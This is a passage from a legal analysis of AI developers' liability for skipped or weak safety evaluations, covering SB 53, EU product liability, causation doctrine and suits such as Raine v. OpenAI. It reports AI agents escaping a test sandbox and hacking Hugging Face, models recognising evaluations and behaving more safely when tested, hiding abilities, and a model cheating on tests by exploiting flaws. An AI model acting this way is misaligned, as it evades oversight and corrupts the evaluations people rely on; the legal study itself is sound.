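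The American caps are fixed sums, so they matter less as a company grows, while the European cap rises with turnover. A developer with revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and 3% of its turnover is $600 million. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or $1 million every minute and a half.

The state caps, however, apply to each violation, and the statutes do not explain how to count violations. Ten skipped tests of one model could count as ten breaches of the framework or as one. If they counted as ten, the state could seek ten times as much. Even then, the maximum in California would be $10 million, about what SB 1047 would have allowed for one violation involving the cheapest model it covered.

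### Federal law

In September 2025, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who published the one-page framework of 2023, introduced a bill with a much harsher sanction. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for the most advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over the material the department needed, which could include code and model weights. A developer that deployed a model without meeting these obligations would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

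If the hospital developer had refused to take part, it would owe at least about $180 million by September, six months after the March release. The $1 million daily penalty is a minimum, unlike the state penalties. The bill would also cover a company that promises nothing, because the government would choose the tests. But a developer would only have to take part in the programme before release, not pass the tests. It could learn that its model was good at hacking and release it anyway without owing the daily penalty.

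Federal law could also remove the state duties, since a valid federal statute or regulation preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed RAISE only days later, according to the National Law Review. The Federal Communications Commission had meanwhile suggested that it might use its regulatory powers to preempt state laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 others in opposing this (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

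An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and it did not stop Illinois from passing SB 315 seven months later. As of December 2026, the risk to the state laws comes from Congress, the courts and federal agencies. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let developers meet some duties by complying with federal rules that officials designate as equivalent. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois would allow it for its whole Act, but only if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits.

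### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity because, as it explained in its safety report, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project said that the framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by a model rated High, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

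OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said that a High cyber rating did not by itself trigger the extra safeguards, and that it had clarified this in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had carried out the assessment, and the dispute was over what it then had to do. The dispute also shows why it is hard to enforce a promise that a company worded itself. If a court accepts the company's later clarification, the company can decide what its policy means on the day it releases the model. But reading every ambiguity against the company may lead careful companies to write shorter policies.

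In September, the Midas Project made further allegations that are closer to a missed assessment. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune, describes a governance framework, published in May, in which OpenAI said it would rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

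OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says it evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and that the May document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. The missing ratings do not prove that OpenAI failed to assess this risk, because a company can run a test without publishing it. But SB 53 also requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework. If the May document is OpenAI's framework under the law, the company may have violated SB 53 whether it skipped the assessment or did it and omitted the summary.

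These remain allegations by an advocacy group, which cannot seek the penalty. The largest state case so far cites other laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they intended "to take decisive action". They noted that OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity.

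California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Its first page cites California's unfair competition law and a section of the state's Civil Code on public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers a whole community), but does not mention SB 53.

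The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Under the older laws, he also does not have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. Their penalty for each violation is smaller, however. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts it at $2,500 per defendant, so the state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

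California alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Its spokesman said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical reports since the Hugging Face hack, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

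The European Commission has had little time to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI models. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines only since 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

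## How does a missed assessment change an injured person's lawsuit?

When the patient in the hospital case sues, the missed cyber evaluation makes it much easier for her to prove breach. It helps less with causation, because she must show that the evaluation would have prevented her injury if it had been run.

### When breaking a statute proves carelessness

Under negligence per se, a plaintiff can prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of US tort law that courts often follow, requires that the statute aim to prevent the type of accident that happened and that the victim belong to the group it protects. The usual rationale, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, is that the legislature has already decided what reasonable care requires, so the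 court borrows its standard.

In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case of 1874, a shipowner broke a law requiring sheep to be kept in pens, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens might well have saved them, but the claim failed because the law was meant to prevent the spread of disease. American courts have more readily allowed claims against shops that illegally sell guns to minors, since those laws exist to keep minors from hurting people with guns.

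If a legislature required cyber evaluations to protect the public from cyberattacks, the patient would probably meet both conditions. She would have more difficulty if the legislature only wanted to keep officials informed about new technology.

SB 53 would give an injured patient a weaker argument because it is aimed at catastrophes and at cyberattacks that a model commits by itself. Suppose the developer promised a cyber evaluation in its framework and skipped it, and a human hacker then used the model to attack her hospital. The developer would say the law was not meant to prevent a human's attack that injured one patient. She could reply that a precaution against a catastrophe also protects people from smaller attacks, but she would still have to explain why the law should cover an attack by a human. She would have a better case if the model had broken into the hospital by itself.

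Some courts also consider whether the statute clearly defines the required conduct, and whether liability would be ruinous compared with the seriousness of the breach. Both points could weaken the injured person's case. SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the company, and the damages from a large cyberattack could ruin almost anyone. A developer's argument against negligence per se would therefore be strongest in the cases where it had hurt the most people.

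### Excuses and exceptions

Even a clear breach does not count as negligence if the defendant has an accepted excuse. The American Law Institute excuses a defendant who took reasonable care in trying to comply, which might cover a developer whose evaluators' computers failed halfway through the evaluation. It also excuses a defendant who neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply, which might cover a developer that reasonably misjudged whether its training run had crossed a legal threshold. Neither excuse helps the hospital developer, which skipped the evaluation to keep up with a competitor.

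Other excuses cover childhood and disability, confusing legal requirements, and cases where obeying the law would have been more dangerous than breaking it. A developer might use the danger excuse if it released a model early to help engineers stop an ongoing attack. LSU Law Center's *The Role of Excuse* notes that the Institute's older list, from 1965, expressly left room for other excuses.

The effect of a breach also depends on the state. Most states apply negligence per se. California presumes the defendant was careless but lets it prove otherwise. Washington state treats most statutory breaches only as evidence of negligence, which a jury can weigh alongside the other evidence.

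A legislature can also prevent victims from using a particular statute in this way. California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, cannot serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. The New York and Illinois laws on frontier models exclude private suits but preserve other remedies, so a plaintiff could argue that negligence is one of those remedies and that she is only borrowing the statute's standard. A developer would answer that she is in effect suing under the statute. If the court agreed, she would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way.

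### Would the evaluation have prevented the attack?

Suppose that the patient proves breach. It is not enough for her to show that the attacker used the developer's model, because negligence law requires a link between her injury and the careless part of the developer's conduct. Ramakrishnan calls this "tortious-aspect causation". For a missed evaluation, she must prove three things:

1. **Detection:** a proper evaluation would have found the model's hacking ability.
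2. **Response:** the developer would then have changed the release, for instance by adding safeguards.
3. **Prevention:** the change would have stopped this attack.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of detection was 70%. If the evaluation had found the ability, there was an 80% chance that the developer would have responded, and if it had responded, an 80% chance that the attack would have failed. The chance that the evaluation would have saved her is then:

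0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448

A civil plaintiff must normally show that her case is more than 50% likely to be true. The probability of the patient's case is only 44.8%, so she receives nothing, although the breach is clear and each step is likely by itself. Jurors who considered the steps one at a time might mistakenly find for her, because she needs all three to be true at once. If the steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of just over 79% for her to win.

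The injured person can improve these odds with better evidence. If the developer has kept the March version of its model, an expert can test it during the lawsuit, whereas a doctor cannot go back and examine a patient as they were in March. If the hacking ability is so obvious that any competent evaluator would have found it, the chance of detection rises to nearly 100% and the total to about 64%, which is enough to win. The expert must use the methods available in March, since newer tools may reveal abilities that no one could have found then.

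The developer's own safety policy may help an injured person prove that the developer would have acted on the assessment, if the policy promised safeguards for models with the ability the attacker used. To show that safeguards would have prevented her injury, she can use the messages on the attacker's laptop to identify which requests a filter would have blocked. The developer will argue that the attacker would have used another company's model instead, and this argument becomes stronger as similar models become freely available.

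### How courts relax the proof of causation

Ramakrishnan thinks causation is less of an obstacle than it appears, because courts often demand less proof of it when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have found him alive, but the appeals court held the defendant liable for full damages.

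Judge Guido Calabresi stated a broader rule in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman became fatally ill after taking a prescribed overdose. If an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The rule fits the hospital case well, since skipping a cyber evaluation is negligent mainly because it makes cyberattacks more likely.

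Such a rule gets the patient's case to a jury but does not guarantee she wins. Jurors who believed the 44.8% figure should still find against her. In practice, juries usually give a single verdict on the whole claim, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weaker evidence of causation.

Cases about missing warnings suggest a narrower solution. When a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. A court could likewise presume that a developer would have heeded its own test results. This would settle only the response step, but on the illustrative figures that is enough:

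0.7 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.56

Rebutting the presumption would also invite punitive damages, because the developer would have to say that it would have released the model unchanged even after learning that the model could attack hospitals.

### Proportional damages and a reversed burden

Lawmakers or courts could go further. Suppose that the patient's losses are $10 million. Three possible rules compare with ordinary negligence as follows:

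| Rule | Award if the evidence supports 44.8% | Award if nobody can estimate the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional damages | $4.48 million | No basis for a figure |
| Reversed burden of proof | Nothing | $10 million |
| Malfunction rule | Nothing | Nothing |

Proportional damages avoid the cutoff at 50%. If 1,000 patients had the same claim, the missing evaluations would have caused about 448 of their injuries, but developers would pay for none of them under ordinary negligence. If the chance of detection were 80% rather than 70%, the probability that a missing evaluation caused each injury would be 51.2%, and developers would pay for all 1,000. Under proportional damages, they would pay for about the amount of harm they caused, although each patient injured by a missing evaluation would receive less than half of her loss.

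Many states already have a similar rule in medicine. A patient whose doctor misses a cancer can recover damages for a reduced chance of survival, even if that chance was never above 50%. Courts have mostly confined this rule to medical cases. With AI models, the parties would also dispute the exact chance that an assessment would have prevented the injury. Lowering the estimated chance from 80% to 60% would cost the patient $1.12 million, and reasonable experts could easily disagree by that much.

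If a court reversed the burden of proof, the developer would have to show that the evaluation would not have prevented the injury. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A missing evaluation can also deprive a victim of evidence.

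However, reversing the burden of proof would not help the patient if the developer could prove the illustrative figures. They imply a 55.2% chance that the attack would have happened anyway, so the developer would rebut the presumption and pay nothing. The reversal helps only when the missing evaluation leaves the court unable to tell whether the attack would have happened anyway, for instance because the developer no longer has the original model. A legislature that wanted to help more victims could require clear and convincing proof from the developer, a higher standard that a 55.2% chance would be unlikely to meet.

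### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule to address a different problem, the cost of proving carelessness. A jury could infer carelessness without further evidence if the developer's model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a person, or violates clear expectations of safety. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it took reasonable care.

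The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not usually happen without it. Products liability has a similar rule for obvious malfunctions. Ramakrishnan applies it to chatbots that encourage suicide or endorse a psychotic user's delusions, where the victim's family may struggle to find an expert witness because many independent evaluators used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on their permission to test new models.

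One objection is that victims would have less reason to seek internal documents, which can reveal dangers to regulators and the public. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make a victim with a good claim bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of bad conduct because it can increase their damages. He points to allegations of rushed testing in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide.

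The rule would add little to the patient's claim, since the missed evaluation already proves carelessness if her state accepts negligence per se. It is also unclear whether a model malfunctions when it writes malware for someone who asks for it. The rule would help a victim more if the developer had completed every required test or if the victim's state required none. In any of these cases, the victim would still have to prove causation.

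### The criminal user

The developer can also argue that the attacker, rather than its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the injury. But under an older American Law Institute rule that Ramakrishnan cites, if the likelihood of a crime is what makes conduct negligent, the crime does not excuse the defendant. A cyber evaluation is a precaution against hackers, so a hacker's attack should not excuse a developer that skipped the evaluation.

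Courts have applied similar reasoning to dangerous materials. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax must take care to prevent its theft and criminal use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that nuclear operators are also liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse.

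Few uses of AI models involve anything as dangerous as anthrax. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches a beginner to code so well that he learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. It seems implausible that the developer should pay merely because its model teaches well. Judges can dismiss such claims by ruling that the defendant had no duty to prevent the crime, just as they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. The injured person should therefore show that the attacker relied on the specific ability that the evaluation was meant to find, rather than on general help with programming.

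Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on AI misuse because they have taken different approaches to gun manufacturers. Some states also divide damages according to fault, so even if the patient wins, a jury might assign most of the blame to the attacker, who has no money, and leave her with only the developer's share.

If the model had attacked the hospital on its own, the developer might try to blame the model. Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

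### The European route

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets victims claim compensation without proving carelessness. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Suppose the hospital is in an EU country and the developer released its model in March 2027.

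The patient could claim for her brain damage. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The hospital could not claim for its servers or lost revenue, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It would need to rely on other national law.

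Once the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. But a developer that never ran a cyber evaluation has no results to disclose, so failing to produce them does not trigger this presumption. The patient would have to look for other documents, such as emails about the decision to skip the evaluation.

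The court also presumes a defect if the product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This presumption resembles negligence per se. It is unclear whether the AI Act's duty to evaluate a model counts as such a requirement. The patient could argue that the AI Act exists partly to protect health and safety, and that the Code of Practice lists cyber offence as a risk. The developer could answer that the presumption concerns unsafe products, whereas the duty to evaluate concerns a company's conduct, and a model can be safe even if nobody has tested it.

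The injured patient would do better to rely also on the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. Selling a model without necessary safeguards looks more like a breach of a product safety rule than failing to produce a test report does. The developer could still argue that the duty concerns large-scale harm, not one patient's injury. Even if she lost this argument, the court would have to consider relevant safety requirements when deciding whether the model was defective.

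If the injured person establishes a defect, causation is simpler to prove than in negligence, because she must connect her injury to the defect rather than to the missing evaluation. If the defect is a lack of safeguards, she doesn't have to show what an evaluation would have found or how the developer would have responded. On the illustrative figures, that leaves roughly the 80% chance that safeguards would have prevented the injury, which is enough to win.

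The directive makes causation easier to establish in other ways too. The court presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect. It can also presume a defect, causation or both when the claimant has shown they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. European judges were already moving in this direction. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes a 2017 ruling that allowed courts to presume causation in vaccine cases without scientific consensus, if the supporting evidence was serious, specific and consistent.

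The developer can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot reduce its liability by arguing that the attacker contributed to the damage. It can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the company knew, so failing to look for defects does not help a developer establish it.

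Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive does not by itself give victims claims against private companies, so they depend on national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Where that is not possible, a victim may have to rely on rules derived from the previous directive, from 1985, which did not mention software.

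### Models that nobody sold

Products liability may not help people whom an unreleased model has injured. In the United States, it applies only to products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan lists several situations that this probably excludes:

- a thief steals the model's weights from the developer;
- a spy intercepts them on their way to a government laboratory for testing;
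- the developer gives a copy to an outside evaluator, and one of the evaluator's employees misuses it;
- the developer publishes the weights without a commercial motive;
- the developer uses the model internally, and it harms someone outside the company.

The European directive has similar gaps. A model stolen from a company's servers before release is not on the market, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products that a company puts into service without selling them, so it might reach some internal uses within the EU, but it would be much harder to apply to a model used only in California.

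The duty of care in ordinary negligence does not depend on a sale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, for example, a negligence claim would not have depended on whether OpenAI had released the model. SB 53 may also help victims of such incidents more than it helps the patient, because no human attacker is involved. If a developer had promised to assess a model before using it internally and then skipped the assessment, a victim could try to cite the breach as proof of negligence. The developer could object that the statute was aimed at much larger disasters, and the victim would still have to prove that the assessment would have prevented the escape.

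## How would a court judge whether an assessment was good enough?

A court has little to judge if no assessment exists. The hospital developer released its model without the required cyber evaluation, so it can hardly claim that it tested carefully, though it can still dispute causation.

Suppose instead two engineers ran a cyber evaluation in February. They spent six days on it, left the model's safeguards switched on and reported that the model could not write working malware. The company released the model in March, and the attack on the hospital followed in September. The patient must prove the evaluation was careless, and the developer has a dated report to show the jury. Lawsuits over frontier models will probably look more like this version, because the large developers all run some tests before release.

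### The cost of another week

Judges have a rough formula for deciding how much care is enough, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

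Here is an example with invented numbers. Another week of testing would have cost the developer $4 million in salaries, computing power and delayed sales. After the six-day evaluation, the model had a 5% chance of contributing to an attack causing $200 million in losses. The extra week would have lowered that chance to 2%.

(0.05 − 0.02) × $200 million = $6 million

The week costs less than the $6 million of expected harm it avoids, so a careful developer would have spent it testing. Suppose another week would have lowered the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.5%. It would have cost $4 million to avoid $1 million of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably stop. Having a stopping point is useful to developers because testers can always think of something else to try.

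But the answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With these costs and losses, the extra week is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than two percentage points. The patient's expert might estimate a reduction of three points and the developer's expert one. They could also disagree about the loss, which includes harm to everyone the release foreseeably put at risk, not just this patient. If the possible loss were $1 billion, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points would justify the week.

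The parties can also dispute the cost of waiting. The developer may want to include the revenue it would have lost to a faster competitor. Most of that revenue would have gone to the competitor, so a court interested in the cost to society would leave most of it out. Jurors seldom see this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and lawyers use the formula to organise their arguments.

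### What other developers do

The developer might say that six days is normal in the industry. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale and the barges sank. A working radio receiver would have picked up the weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied one. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

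Custom still counts as evidence. A developer that tests much less than its competitors will struggle to justify it, while matching their testing is a decent but incomplete defense. Courts give custom more weight in cases against doctors, whom they commonly judge by the profession's customary practice. Frontier developers would benefit from the same treatment, but there are only a handful of them and they are racing one another. If one shortens its testing and the others follow to keep up, the customary standard drops even though nobody has concluded that shorter tests are safe.

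If the developer had promised a month of testing in its own policy, the jury would probably hear about the promise. But courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what care requires, not as the legal standard, because a company may choose to do more than the law demands. Whether the state can collect a penalty for the broken promise, as under SB 53, is a separate question.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

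The leading pending case about the quality of an AI company's testing concerns ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims include negligence and strict products liability.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, and then moved the launch of GPT-4o from later in the year to 13 May. It alleges that OpenAI met that date by compressing months of planned safety evaluation into one week, "according to reports". It also says that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (adversarial testing), and that OpenAI's preparedness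 team later described the process as "squeezed".

Two other families' complaints, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also allege that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a single week. The repetition adds little evidence, because the complaints seem to draw on the same journalism. All three quote an employee who said that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, a remark that Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* traces to the Washington Post. To prove the allegation at trial, the families would need test plans, internal messages and witnesses.

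OpenAI disputes the account, saying in its answer to the complaint that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company also invokes Section 230, a federal law that has largely shielded online platforms from lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI says the original complaint quoted the teenager's chats selectively, and it has given the court the transcripts under seal.

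OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* separately reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. This doesn't necessarily contradict the families. The red teamers used snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion, and OpenAI could still have rushed the final evaluation. A court would need to know which tests remained for the last week, which version the testers had, and whether anybody tried long conversations about suicide.

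The last point matters because a longer evaluation helps the Raines only if it would have covered the relevant danger. According to their complaint, the preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks. Another month of testing whether GPT-4o could help build a biological weapon would not have helped their son.

No law on frontier models required OpenAI to test GPT-4o in May 2024, so the case concerns ordinary reasonable care, not a required assessment. Some of the related suits plead negligence per se, but they base those claims on criminal statutes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight cases, four of which allege that OpenAI broke California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide. One of the four also alleges manslaughter.

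No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately. A San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of the cases against OpenAI on 30 January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 of them, while The Volokh Conspiracy counted 12. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported the same day that families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

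Much of the argument so far is about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the strict products liability claims would probably fail, and the families would depend more on negligence, where the quality of the testing matters most. An earlier suit against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, offers limited guidance. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court in that case treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

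### Why two competent tests can disagree

The Raines' most specific evidence about testing comes from OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published results for the older GPT-4o. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message and recorded one reply, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The Raines argue in their complaint that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

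If that is right, the flaw was in the test's design, and six more months of testing single messages would not have revealed it. The figures don't prove the whole argument, because the two sets of tests may have differed in more than the number of turns, and a score on difficult test conversations is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI can also say that it published the second figure 15 months after the launch. The family's best reply is that a company building a chatbot with a memory, for long conversations, could have thought of testing long conversations without any new research.

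The results of a cyber evaluation depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities (known as elicitation). In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, described a project called Naptime. It gave existing language models tools a human researcher would use, such as a debugger and a way to run code. The best score on one published set of tests, which measured whether models could exploit a common type of memory error, rose from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.00. Two teams could therefore have tested similar models in good faith and reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous they were.

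The hospital developer's engineers left the safeguards on, so their result is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from the model. It is harder to say how much a careful team must do after switching the safeguards off. The team could spend another day on better tools, another week on training the model for the task, or another month on both. Applying the Hand formula requires knowing what each step would have achieved, but the developer can't know that without taking that step.

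Models can also behave differently during tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test might behave more safely than it would with a customer, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety. This does not show that the testers were careless, particularly if no better test existed.

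After a test is run, someone must still decide how to score it. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

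Both ways of scoring are defensible. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do useful work should count cheating as a failure, because the work remains undone, while someone worried about hacking may see cheating as a sign of ability. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them. A court could fairly criticise a developer for choosing the rule after seeing the results, or for hiding the range, but it would have little basis for saying that only one of the two numbers was reasonable.

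### Who explains this to a jury?

Jurors would learn about elicitation and scoring from expert witnesses, but a judge first decides whether each expert may testify. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges consider whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field generally accepts it. In California courts, trial judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

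Evaluations of dangerous capabilities do badly on several of these measures. Nobody knows the error rate of an elicitation method, and developers may replace the models a paper describes before the paper passes peer review. An expert who says "a careful team would have needed three weeks" may have only experience to rely on. That can be enough, since courts let surgeons and engineers testify from experience, but the expert still has to explain how that experience supports an estimate of three weeks rather than two.

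Strict screening of experts would hurt plaintiffs more than defendants. The patient must prove that the evaluation was careless, so she will probably lose if the judge excludes both sides' experts. An expert's test of the March version would be easier to defend than an opinion about the proper number of days, because other experts can repeat the test.

The plaintiff also has to find the expert. The ties between evaluators and AI companies that Ramakrishnan describes matter more here, because she cannot challenge the quality of a test without an evaluator, whereas she would barely need one to prove breach if the developer had done no testing. Judges can appoint a neutral expert, though they seldom do, and can order a developer to give an expert confidential access to a model, but neither power increases the number of people who know how to do the work.

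### Judging the decision after the disaster

A jury considering the six-day evaluation already knows what happened at the hospital. People who know how something turned out think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave people the same facts about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who decided in advance thought the precaution was necessary. Among those who learned that a flood had happened, more than half thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Warning this second group about hindsight bias made little difference.

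In the worked example, the developer faced a 5% risk of an attack after six days of testing. Nineteen out of twenty such releases would cause no attack, but a jury would hear only about the one that did. A developer could therefore lose even if stopping after six days had been a sensible decision. It could argue that hindsight bias makes the disaster look more likely than it was, but that argument has no bearing on whether the engineers switched the safeguards off.

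A judge can reduce the problem by holding the trial in stages, so that the jury decides whether the testing was careless before it hears about the injuries. The rules of evidence also help defendants. A plaintiff generally can't use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, because allowing this could discourage defendants from making them. In *Raine*, this rule may keep OpenAI's later parental controls out of the negligence claims. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict products liability, so the jury might still hear about the controls for the strict liability claims.

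### Should the judge check the process or the conclusion?

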